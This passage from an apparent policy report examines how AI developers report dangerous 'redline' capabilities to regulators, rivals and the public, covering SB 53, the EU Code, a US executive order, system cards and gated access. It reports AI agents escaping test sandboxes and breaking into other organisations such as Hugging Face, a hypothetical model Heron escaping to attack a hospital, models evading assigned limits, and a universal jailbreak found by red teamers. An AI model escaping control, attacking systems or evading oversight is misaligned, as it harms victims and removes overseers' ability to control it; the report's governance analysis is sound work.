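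The Commission's other powers may matter more for redline findings, because it can use them before anything has gone wrong. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A scientific panel can also alert the AI Office to a model it suspects of posing a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. For a company with $2 billion in annual turnover, a fine of 3% would be $60 million, which is 60 times California's maximum for one violation.

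**US federal law.** Federal duties come from laws written for other purposes. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This rule now covers Anthropic, which completed its stock market listing in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable. But the rule applies only to incidents, and discovering that a model could attack a bank is not an incident. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that conceals known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards. If a company makes no claims about a new capability, the commission has fewer grounds to act.

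### A finding in an internal model

Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model that broke into practice networks, is a privately held company with headquarters in California and $2 billion in revenue. It trained Heron with 2 × 10^26 operations, and its engineers started using the model in late December 2026. On 4 January 2027, further tests show that Heron can break into hardened corporate networks unaided. The developer sent its last internal-use summary to California on 1 December, and it hopes to release Heron in the United States and Europe on 3 May.

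| Date | California | New York | EU | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Nothing due | Nothing due | Notice that Heron will pass 10^25 operations | Nothing due |
| 4 January (finding) | Nothing due | Nothing due | Nothing due | Nothing due |
| 7 January (72 hours) | Nothing due | No incident report | Nothing due | Nothing due |
| 19 January (15 days) | No incident report | No incident report | Nothing due | Nothing due |
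| 1 March | Summary of internal-use risk | No incident report | Nothing due | Nothing due |
| 3 April | Nothing due | No incident report | Nothing due | Voluntary access could begin |
| 3 May (release) | No incident report | No incident report | Model Report to the AI Office | Nothing due |

The developer does not have to report the finding in any document until 1 March, 56 days after the test. If it had sent its previous summary on 3 January, the wait would have been about three months. The developer must also publish information when it releases Heron, but by then the engineers would have been using it for four months.

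The EU notice would have come much earlier. Heron passed 10^25 operations after 5% of its training, and the developer must have known in advance that it would. But the notice depends on the plan to sell Heron in Europe. If the developer keeps the model for its own use, the AI Act may not apply, since it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Signatories to the Code are expected to manage risks throughout a model's life, so a signatory has a reason to tell the AI Office about a danger in a model it uses only internally, even where its legal duty is unclear.

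Suppose instead that Heron escapes on 25 January and breaks into a hospital's computers, and the developer finds out the same day. If the attack costs the hospital $3 million and hurts nobody, California probably requires no report. Under the EU Code, the developer would have until 27 January if the attack seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and until 30 January if it was a serious breach of another kind. If a patient dies, the developer must report to New York by 28 January, to the EU by 4 February and to California by 9 February. California's deadline drops to 24 hours if further deaths are imminent. (The EU dates assume that the act covers Heron.)

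### Proposals to widen the duty

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it had opposed earlier state legislation. It wants the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are being trained or evaluated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI defines these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not a model that could carry out such an attack and hadn't attempted one.

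State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, previously sponsored a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

A bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This disclosure would help with redlines on AI research, because a company could cross them internally without releasing anything.

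The simplest change would be to require developers to report a redline determination confidentially within a few days. But companies would then have a reason to test less, because a developer that never finds a dangerous capability never has to report one. Lawmakers could avoid this by counting those days from when a developer can no longer rule a capability out, since weak tests would then lead to more reports. Officials would receive some false alarms, but a short confidential notice is a small burden compared with halting a release.

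### Executive Order 14409

The US government sees some models before release, under an arrangement that President Donald Trump set up in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", directed a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop a framework for reviewing frontier models. Developers give the government access for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that participation is voluntary, because an executive order cannot create new mandatory rules without powers Congress has already granted.

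The White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish it, according to Semafor. Developers therefore can't look up which capabilities trigger a review or how much evidence the government needs. The review reportedly covers only the most advanced products of US developers and exempts cheaper ones. This keeps the workload down, but a cheaper model that matches last year's most advanced models could have the same dangerous capability and not be reviewed.

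The government has shown that it can compel developers as well as ask for their cooperation. In the weeks after the order, it used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals, to take Anthropic's frontier models offline. The outage lasted 19 days by De Mooy's count, or 18 by others. De Mooy reports that customers lost the service without warning, and that the government had published neither its criteria nor a route to reinstatement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then went through a two-week restricted rollout. Companies could reasonably conclude that agreeing to a voluntary review was safer than refusing one.

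The suspension could also discourage disclosure. Published rules let a developer predict roughly what will happen after it reports a redline finding to a government. If the government can suspend a developer's products under unpublished criteria, the developer has a reason to report late or describe the finding in the mildest terms it can defend. The effect might be small at companies that want good relations with Washington, but candour matters most for the most serious findings.

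### Secrecy and published criteria

Semafor argues for secrecy on the grounds that the review isn't a safety certificate. Nobody yet knows how to certify a frontier model as safe, so publishing a procedure could suggest that the government knows more than it does. On this view, early access is meant to give the government a head start in using new cyber capabilities and defending against them, which it would naturally keep private. Publication also carries practical risks, since companies could train models to pass published tests and attackers could use detailed results to choose a model or a target.

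De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay secret, but she argues that officials can hide their methods and still publish the rules that decide who faces a review. US export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published limits for things like encryption strength and computer performance but kept its assessment methods classified. A company could tell from a product's specifications whether it needed permission.

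She wants the government to name the categories of capability that trigger a review, limit its length, and allow release by default when the time runs out. To keep a model off the market after that, officials would have to cite a legal power and explain why they were using it. Developers could appeal to another authority, and the public would get annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, for how long and with what result.

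Release by default is the riskiest of these ideas. A dangerous model could be released because reviewers ran out of time, particularly if its developer had supplied it late or without the right tools. De Mooy's proposal should reduce this risk by allowing a delay when officials still need evidence, though a developer would want limits on how often officials could use it.

The case for publishing the criteria is stronger than the case for keeping them secret, because the arguments for secrecy mostly concern tests and results. Telling developers that autonomous hacking triggers a review would barely help an attacker, since the companies' own frameworks already list it. Publishing the length and outcome of a review would reveal only slightly more. Criteria for AI would be harder to write than a limit on encryption, given how vague the companies' thresholds are, but developers would still learn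 more from a vague public category than from a secret one.

Days after Trump signed the order, his administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill before Congress, would partly counter this by requiring the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident.

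### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar events. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Other attorneys general had already demanded answers, including a coalition that wrote to OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

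California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws older than SB 53, not on SB 53 itself. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law lets the state act against conditions that endanger the community.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control, while it knowingly used a flawed environment and broke its own internal policies. He claims that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. It learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is alarming but hard to interpret, because visiting a forbidden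 website and attacking a company could each count as one loss of control.

Much of the complaint is about reporting. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. He alleges that the company answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. SB 53 was little help to him. Incident reports under the act are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed any. The state had already said that the best-known attack did not require one.

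OpenAI replied that California's suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a statement quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company cited its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published, and said it would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office. In September, it had also published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency when unsure how much an incident mattered.

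The first part of this reply is partly right. Anthropic has also disclosed that its models broke into other organisations during tests, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to one company's culture. But this doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people, because competitors' failures don't excuse a company for promising constant oversight and not providing it. OpenAI's published reports are better evidence against the charge of secrecy, although they would not excuse an incomplete response to a subpoena.

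Bonta wants the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky. He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, but they could be much larger if the court counted each misled customer separately. Even so, a court order on testing would probably affect OpenAI more than the fines, and the state may obtain documents through the legal process that it did not get with its subpoena.

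Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), but no court had yet tested them. The public nuisance claim may be the harder of the two to prove, because Bonta has to show a continuing danger and OpenAI can argue that it has since changed how it tests models.

### Coordinated disclosure

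A report to a regulator protects people only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Software security already has a system for this. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details only after the maker has had time to fix it, often about 90 days. When a flaw affects many products, a central coordinator contacts all of their makers.

In 2024 researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a similar system for dangerous AI capabilities. A developer or outside tester would report a finding to a coordinator in the US government, who would check how serious it was and pass it to the agencies and companies best placed to prepare. If a model could break into hospital networks, the recipients might include the makers of hospital software and the agency responsible for cyber defence. If a model could help people order dangerous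 DNA, they would include the companies that synthesise DNA and screen their orders. SecureBio found that Astra produced a full-mark answer on evading such screening, and those companies would want to see a result like that before the public does.

An early warning gives defenders more time to fix vulnerable systems before criminals get the same capability. Suppose defenders who know about a new kind of attack fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 30 days, and criminals get an equally capable model 90 days after the original finding. If the developer tells defenders on the first day, they have 90 days to work, and 0.5^3, or 12.5%, of the systems are still vulnerable when criminals get the model. If the developer waits 60 days, defenders have only 30 days, and 50% of the systems are still vulnerable, four times as many.

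The comparison with software flaws is limited because no one can issue a patch against a model's general ability to find flaws, as a software maintainer can for a single flaw. Defenders may need to replace old systems or hire more staff, which takes longer than 90 days. Biological defences can take years. Coordinated disclosure is therefore most useful for cyber capabilities, where a developer can often report the specific flaws its model found as well as warning about the model.

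Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. Defenders need to know what kind of attack to expect, but an attacker could use the same information to decide what to try. The coordinator could reduce the risk by sending each recipient only what it needs. For example, a hospital software maker needs to know which of its products are vulnerable, but not the prompts that made the model attack them.

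The choice of coordinator may also affect whether warnings are passed on. Under Executive Order 14409, the reviews are led by the NSA, which both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. If a model finds a flaw in software that a foreign government uses, the agency may prefer to leave it unfixed. Semafor's case for early access includes the usefulness of new capabilities in offensive operations. An agency whose main job was defence would have less reason to withhold a warning, although it might also have fewer experts able to understand one.

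### What developers tell each other

Rival developers have a practical reason to share findings because they often train similar models within months of each other. If one company discovers that a new training method makes models much better at evading monitoring, the others may be about to use the same method. A warning could lead them to add a test or delay an internal rollout.

Some developers can report redline findings to each other through the Frontier Model Forum. In 2025 its member companies, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, such as ways of getting past a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models; and capabilities of concern, which can include redline findings. Outsiders cannot see how often or how quickly companies report capabilities. Companies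 probably find it easier to share ways of defeating safeguards than capabilities, because telling a rival what an unreleased model can do also reveals how far ahead they are.

The original members are all American, which leaves out developers elsewhere that may reach the same capability soon afterwards. Competition law is another constraint. Companies can usually share safety information without much difficulty, but they would take a greater legal risk if they used the same meetings to agree on release dates.

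In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt a common measure of capability based on how well a model predicts text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added that the company was already being open about its progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Competitors could use such a measure to learn earlier that a model is about to become much stronger, but they would still have to test for particular redline capabilities.

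## Telling the public

The public usually learns about a redline finding from the developer's own publications. The most detailed is the system card, which developers normally publish on the day they release a model. The safety framework comes earlier and sets the thresholds. Some developers also publish a risk report every few months, and a developer can announce a finding at any time, as OpenAI did with Astra.

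An Anthropic system card covers one new model, while a risk report covers all the company's models, according to Section 2 of an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card. If a new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic must discuss how it changes the last risk report.

| Document | California, SB 53 (large developers) | EU Code of Practice (signatories) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, review it yearly, and publish material changes within 30 days | Send it to the AI Office; publish a summary if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
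| System card | Publish the required information by release, in a card or elsewhere | Send a Model Report to the AI Office by release; publish a summary on the same condition |
| Periodic risk report | No duty to publish | No separate duty to publish |
| Advance announcement | No duty | No duty |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and update it annually, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) explains. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, they must also publish reports that summarise a model's capabilities, intended uses, risk assessments, third-party evaluations and protections. A system card with this information meets the reporting requirement. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

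The EU relies more on private documents. Besides the Model Report, developers keep technical documentation that the AI Office and companies building on the model can request, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

OpenAI (2026) published its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May. It covers risk assessment, model reporting, security and incident response. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic has a similar pair of documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework.

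OpenAI's use of two frameworks could weaken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under the act. If OpenAI's framework for this purpose is the new one, a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may not be enforceable. A company that broke such a promise might still have misled the public, but that is harder to prove than a breach of a written rule. The new framework did not exist when The Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

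### What a reader needs

To judge a redline decision, an outsider needs to know:

1. the threshold, quoted in full, with the date of the policy it comes from
2. the tests, the exact version of the model, and the effort that went into elicitation, including token budgets and whether safeguards were off
3. the results, with sample sizes, margins of error, and scores for comparable people or models
4. the determination, who made it and why, and what result would have changed it
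5. the safeguards, and how long skilled attackers tried to get past them
6. which outsiders checked any of this, what access they had, who paid them and who approved their text
7. what the developer withheld, and why

Sample sizes matter because a percentage can make weak evidence look strong. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that in one evaluation, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5. If testers ran both models equally often and caught the older one 20 times and the newer one 3 times, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 50% to 95%. If they caught the models 2,000 and 300 times, the range would narrow to 83% to 87%.

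The effort behind a safeguard test is just as important. In six hours of expert red teaming, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, OpenAI claimed to have addressed the problem and said its own tests confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks. Readers had to take the company's word for this. A statement that testers found no jailbreak means little unless readers know how long experts tried to find one.

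### The Claude Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day it released the model. Most people who open a system card probably read only the executive summary, so the table applies the checklist to that part.

| Item | What Anthropic gives in the executive summary | What a reader can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Short paraphrases of CB-1, CB-2 and the AI research threshold | The full wording, in Anthropic's published policy |
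| Tests and elicitation | For weapons, a reference to an "evaluation portfolio"; for AI research, a reference to internal measures | Neither the tests nor the effort, from the summary alone |
| Results | On weapons, only modest differences from Claude Mythos 5.1; on AI research, the same ability or slightly more; no figures or margins of error | Whether this fits what Anthropic reported about Mythos 5.1 |
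| Determination | CB-1 reached; CB-2 not reached; no sustained doubling of research speed due to AI | Whether the reasons match the policy, but not whether the underlying judgments are right |
| Safeguards | The biological safeguards used for Fable 5 and 5.1; no evidence of a critical-severity cyber jailbreak | What the public product blocks, but not how hard Anthropic's testers tried to break it |
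| Outside checks | External findings "consistent with" the decision on AI research; none mentioned for weapons | METR's own published summary |
| Material withheld | None mentioned alongside these findings | Nothing |

The CB-1 finding needs the least checking, because an error there would mainly lead to unnecessary safeguards. A mistaken finding that the model has not reached CB-2 could expose the public to a much greater danger.

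Anthropic bases its CB-2 decision for Opus 5.5 on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. It says Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that it had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and that these limit the newer model's ability to replace scarce experts. Readers therefore also need Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in which the company said it held its CB-2 judgment "with some uncertainty". The Opus 5.5 summary doesn't repeat this warning, although a decision that depends on the earlier judgment is unlikely to be more certain.

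Outsiders can't easily repeat the tests. Anyone can buy access to Opus 5.5, but Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, so hacking tests run through the ordinary product would mostly measure the older model. The biological safeguards also hinder independent weapons tests because they block the answers that testers would need to examine.

Outside evidence is better on AI research. METR (2026) examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR could query the model for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks. It called the evaluation preliminary and did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold. Anthropic's phrase "consistent with" is therefore a modest claim and does not mean that METR confirmed the decision. A "dramatic" acceleration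 is also not necessarily a doubling.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the claim about doubling research speed without the company's records of its research speed, staff and computing power. Anthropic could publish these figures as an index, set to 100 in a past year. This would show whether research was approaching double speed without revealing the size of the company's budget.

Readers without special access can learn something by comparing system cards. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, the company said it had rated the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5 as very low. In the later Mythos 5.1 card, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because recent incidents in cyber evaluations had made it less certain. Anthropic was candid about the change, but it attached no number to either rating, so readers can tell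 that the rated risk rose but not by how much.

### What to withhold

Publishing some details would help attackers, including the names of pathogens, laboratory steps that the model got right, prompts that defeated its safeguards, and unfixed software flaws. Developers also have good reason to keep exact test questions private, because future models may learn the answers in training.

A developer can publish evidence of a capability without giving details of the software flaws the model exploited. OpenAI described how Astra escaped a browser's sandbox, how long the escape took and how many copies of the model it used. Readers can judge the result from that description.

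Biological results can be published the same way. Suppose a developer gives a harmless laboratory problem to 40 biologists with no training in virology. Of the 20 who use the model, 12 solve it, compared with 3 of the 20 who don't. The developer could publish those numbers, the participants' training and the time they had, and describe the problem only as a common cause of failure in virology. This would show readers that the model helped substantially without teaching an attacker how to solve the problem.

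Publishing the number of experts, the length of a test or the margin of error almost never helps an attacker. A developer that withholds these details needs another reason, such as protecting a trade secret, and should state it. Safeguard results are harder to publish safely, because a precise list of what a classifier misses would show attackers what to try. The developer could publish the overall failure rate and the hours its testers spent, and give the list only to outside evaluators.

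SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### Whether redaction hides weak evidence

Readers cannot tell whether a redacted paragraph contains dangerous instructions or an embarrassingly small experiment, so they have reason to suspect that developers use safety as an excuse. Anthropic published its August 2026 *Risk Report* in redacted form with a section on the scope of the redactions, but readers still cannot check the company's choices.

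The suspicion is hard to test, because a developer that hid weak evidence would leave little sign of it. But developers do publish a lot of weak evidence. Anthropic released the original numbers from its survey of 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6, which is how critics knew to object. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complained that Anthropic's tests of autonomy were fully saturated and that the company was "going on vibes".

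In another awkward result from the Mythos 5.1 card, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range for Anthropic's second-tier threshold on harmful manipulation when tested on planning and running a simulated influence campaign. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Disclosing the result made it possible for readers to dispute how Anthropic handled it, and they could fairly do so because an inconclusive result is a reason for caution under a "cannot rule out" standard.

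Omission is probably a bigger problem than redaction, because a visible redaction shows readers that something is missing, while they may never learn of a test the developer doesn't mention. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, and a summary can leave out an unwelcome result without any formal redaction. Medical researchers address a similar problem by registering trials before they begin. An AI developer could likewise publish a list of planned tests, with dangerous details removed, and account for each one in the system card.

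Outsiders who see an unredacted report can tell whether a passage withheld from the public contains something dangerous or just a poor experiment. The EU's AI Office receives the full Model Report, except where national security law prevents it. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers to see full or lightly redacted risk reports in some circumstances.

The reviewer may not be free to publish everything it finds. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol, because the company had shared sensitive information. For Opus 5.5, METR drafted its summary, and Anthropic could then review and edit the text before METR approved it. Developers need some way to protect secrets, but a right of approval can also lead to softer criticism. A contract could let the reviewer publish one sentence that the developer cannot change, stating whether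 the withheld material would alter a reasonable reader's conclusion.

### Late and missing cards

A model card published after release comes too late for people who have already used the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, saying the release was experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August.

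Google's explanation was weak, because people could already use the model and calling it experimental did not make it less capable. OpenAI's was better in principle, since writing a full card for every minor model would take a lot of work for little benefit. But readers had to trust OpenAI to decide which models were minor.

SB 53 now requires a developer to publish its report by the time it makes a frontier model available to third parties, except for development or testing, so calling a model experimental would probably not justify a delay. The law defines frontier models by training compute, which companies rarely disclose, so an outsider would still struggle to check a claim that a model falls below the threshold.

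Sometimes only part of the disclosure is late. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was already correcting the card on 6 February 2026 but did not publish its report on the model's sabotage risk until 10 February. That day, it also changed the card's description of an earlier commitment from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models". Anthropic said the new wording accurately matched the original promise. A public changelog is valuable because it lets readers check such edits, and one added word can exempt a model from a commitment.

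Safeguards can change after a model's card is published. Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card when it replaced a safeguard on AI development work with one that passes requests to an Opus model. Anyone who relies on a card should therefore note which version they read.

### Findings about unreleased models

Neither California nor the EU requires a developer to tell the public about a redline capability in a model it uses only internally. Risk reports partly fill this gap. Anthropic's August report discusses its coverage of unreleased models, and one model it assesses appears only as "Model 2". METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers also work with METR to publish evidence about internal incidents, whether AI agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up research. METR takes no payment for this work but depends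 on developers for access.

Anthropic disclosed much more about Claude Mythos Preview. It published a 245-page system card, R&D World reports, although it had decided against a general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Section 1* of the online summary, this was the first system card published for a model that was not generally available commercially. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners, so SB 53 would probably have required a report anyway, though a shorter one.

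The main argument against announcing a finding early is that it helps attackers. They learn that the capability exists, which gives them a reason to look for it in other models, and they learn which company's weights to steal. A developer should therefore secure the weights before it says anything in public.

Secrecy gains little time when competitors are close behind. About two weeks after Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matched an early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated corporate network. If Anthropic had kept quiet, hospitals and banks would have had about two weeks less warning before attackers could try a similar model, though OpenAI's safeguards would have hindered those attackers.

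A short announcement without technical details gives defenders a reason to spend money on security while giving attackers little they can use. The case for delaying an announcement is stronger in biology, where defences are slow to build and even a hint about which approach works could remain useful to an attacker for years.

### Employees who disclose a finding

An employee may know about a redline finding that the company has decided not to publish. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists whistleblower protection among the law's main provisions, but the protection covers only some employees and some kinds of disclosure.

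SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

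These rules leave out people who may be the first to notice a problem. An outside contractor who runs tests is not an employee, and a programmer who sees a model break into a system may not count as having a safety job. The act also does not protect anyone for taking a finding to a journalist or posting it online. Even a safety researcher might not be protected, because a model that scores above a threshold in a secure laboratory may not yet pose a specific danger to anyone.

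California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but it mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, and a developer that says nothing about an internal redline finding may not be breaking any law. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act, is broader in that it covers contractors and protects people who go public when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent, but it too requires a suspected breach.

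Lawmakers could protect anyone, including contractors, who reports a redline finding to a named authority, whether or not the company has broken a rule. Whether to protect people who go straight to the press is a harder question, because an alarmed employee might publish details that help an attacker. A reasonable compromise would be to protect public disclosure only if the authority failed to respond by a deadline and the employee left those details out.

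## Restricting who can use a redline capability

A developer that finds a redline capability in a model has to decide who may use it. The developer could keep the model to itself, or release it to everyone and watch for misuse. Three common arrangements fall between these two options.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main drawback | Harms it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Nobody outside the company can misuse the model | Nobody outside benefits, and a competitor may release a similar model anyway | Irreversible harms where few people have a legitimate use, such as new biological weapons |
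| Named partners | The developer knows every user and can give defenders a head start | It reaches few organisations, usually large ones | Software flaws that a few companies can fix for everybody |
| Vetted users | It reaches thousands of professionals | Vetting makes mistakes, and thieves can steal approved accounts | Hacking skills that defenders need in their daily work |
| General release, capability blocked | The public gets everything else the model can do | The block can fail, and it stops some harmless work | Abilities that most customers never need, such as help with dangerous pathogens |
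| General release with monitoring | The developer refuses few people | Harm may come before the developer acts | Harms that build up slowly and that people can stop, such as fraud |

Whether to restrict access to a capability depends mostly on how much damage one misuse could do and how many people need it for legitimate purposes. A fraudster usually has to deceive many victims to make much money, so a developer that monitors accounts can often step in early. Someone who lacks one step in making a biological weapon may need the model only once, and monitoring would reveal the request after they had the answer.

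Hacking is the hardest case because defenders and attackers start with the same work. Both look for flaws in software, and both may need to exploit a flaw to prove that it is real. If a developer stopped its model from doing this work for anyone, hospitals and banks would lose a good tool, while criminals would look for another model. Far fewer people need the dangerous parts of biology, although a lot of ordinary research resembles those parts.

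### How gating works

Gated access starts with identity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security workers versions of its models with fewer restrictions, in three tiers.

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
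| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, including writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A firm that tests other companies' defences can qualify for the middle tier with an accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A company's own testing team has to prove that the company runs a serious security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. This evidence shows who an applicant is and what work they have done, but not whether an employee intends to misuse the model.

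Developers also check what the capability will be used for. By default, Anthropic's approved users may work only on their own organisation's systems. A security company needs separate approval to serve customers, and those customers may not prompt the model themselves. All three tiers prohibit extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data.

An approved account is valuable to a thief, so the programmes have strict login rules. Until 15 December 2026, Anthropic's lowest tier accepts API keys (the codes that let software use an account) only if they expire within seven days, and after that date it accepts none. OpenAI requires individual applicants to own a physical security key.

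A developer can offer the same model to the public and to vetted users with different safeguards. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. The safeguards can also differ by field. Anthropic planned to lift the biology restrictions for selected researchers while keeping the cyber restrictions, so someone who stole one of their accounts would get no extra help with cyberattacks.

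Classifiers do most of the blocking by screening requests and answers in real time. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead and the user is told. The same happens with suspected distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers to train its own. A weaker answer annoys people less than a refusal does, so Anthropic can block more requests. This is safe only if the older model has adequate safeguards of its own.

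Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It widened the block to cover most biology and chemistry because it worried that well-resourced attackers could benefit from help with advanced research that looks legitimate. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and a classifier that checks one question at a time cannot easily distinguish the two uses.

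Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, because an attacker can divide a harmful project into steps that each seem innocent. Anthropic therefore keeps traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also requires, by default, that people be able to review what the automated monitors flag. Some businesses object because they want nothing stored. Under Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, eligible customers who already have an exemption from storage can keep it for now, so investigators have less evidence about some of the people who have the most dangerous version. Anthropic plans to replace the exemption with automated monitoring of records that stay on the customer's own systems.

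Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a user's access at any time, at its sole discretion. Withdrawing access prevents further misuse, but the user keeps any exploit they have already written.

### Mythos, Astra and Argon

In April 2026, Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of named partners that, according to its *Project Glasswing*, included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The partners were to use it to secure important software before others had similar tools. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* puts the original group at nearly 50 and the later expansion at about 150.

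Anthropic released the public version, Fable 5, on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. Anthropic says it built better ones after doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch. That is plausible, but a company that wants to sell a model also has a reason to find its new safeguards good enough. In October, Anthropic opened its three tiers to applications for Mythos 5.1 and moved its Glasswing partners into the top tier without a new review for current models.

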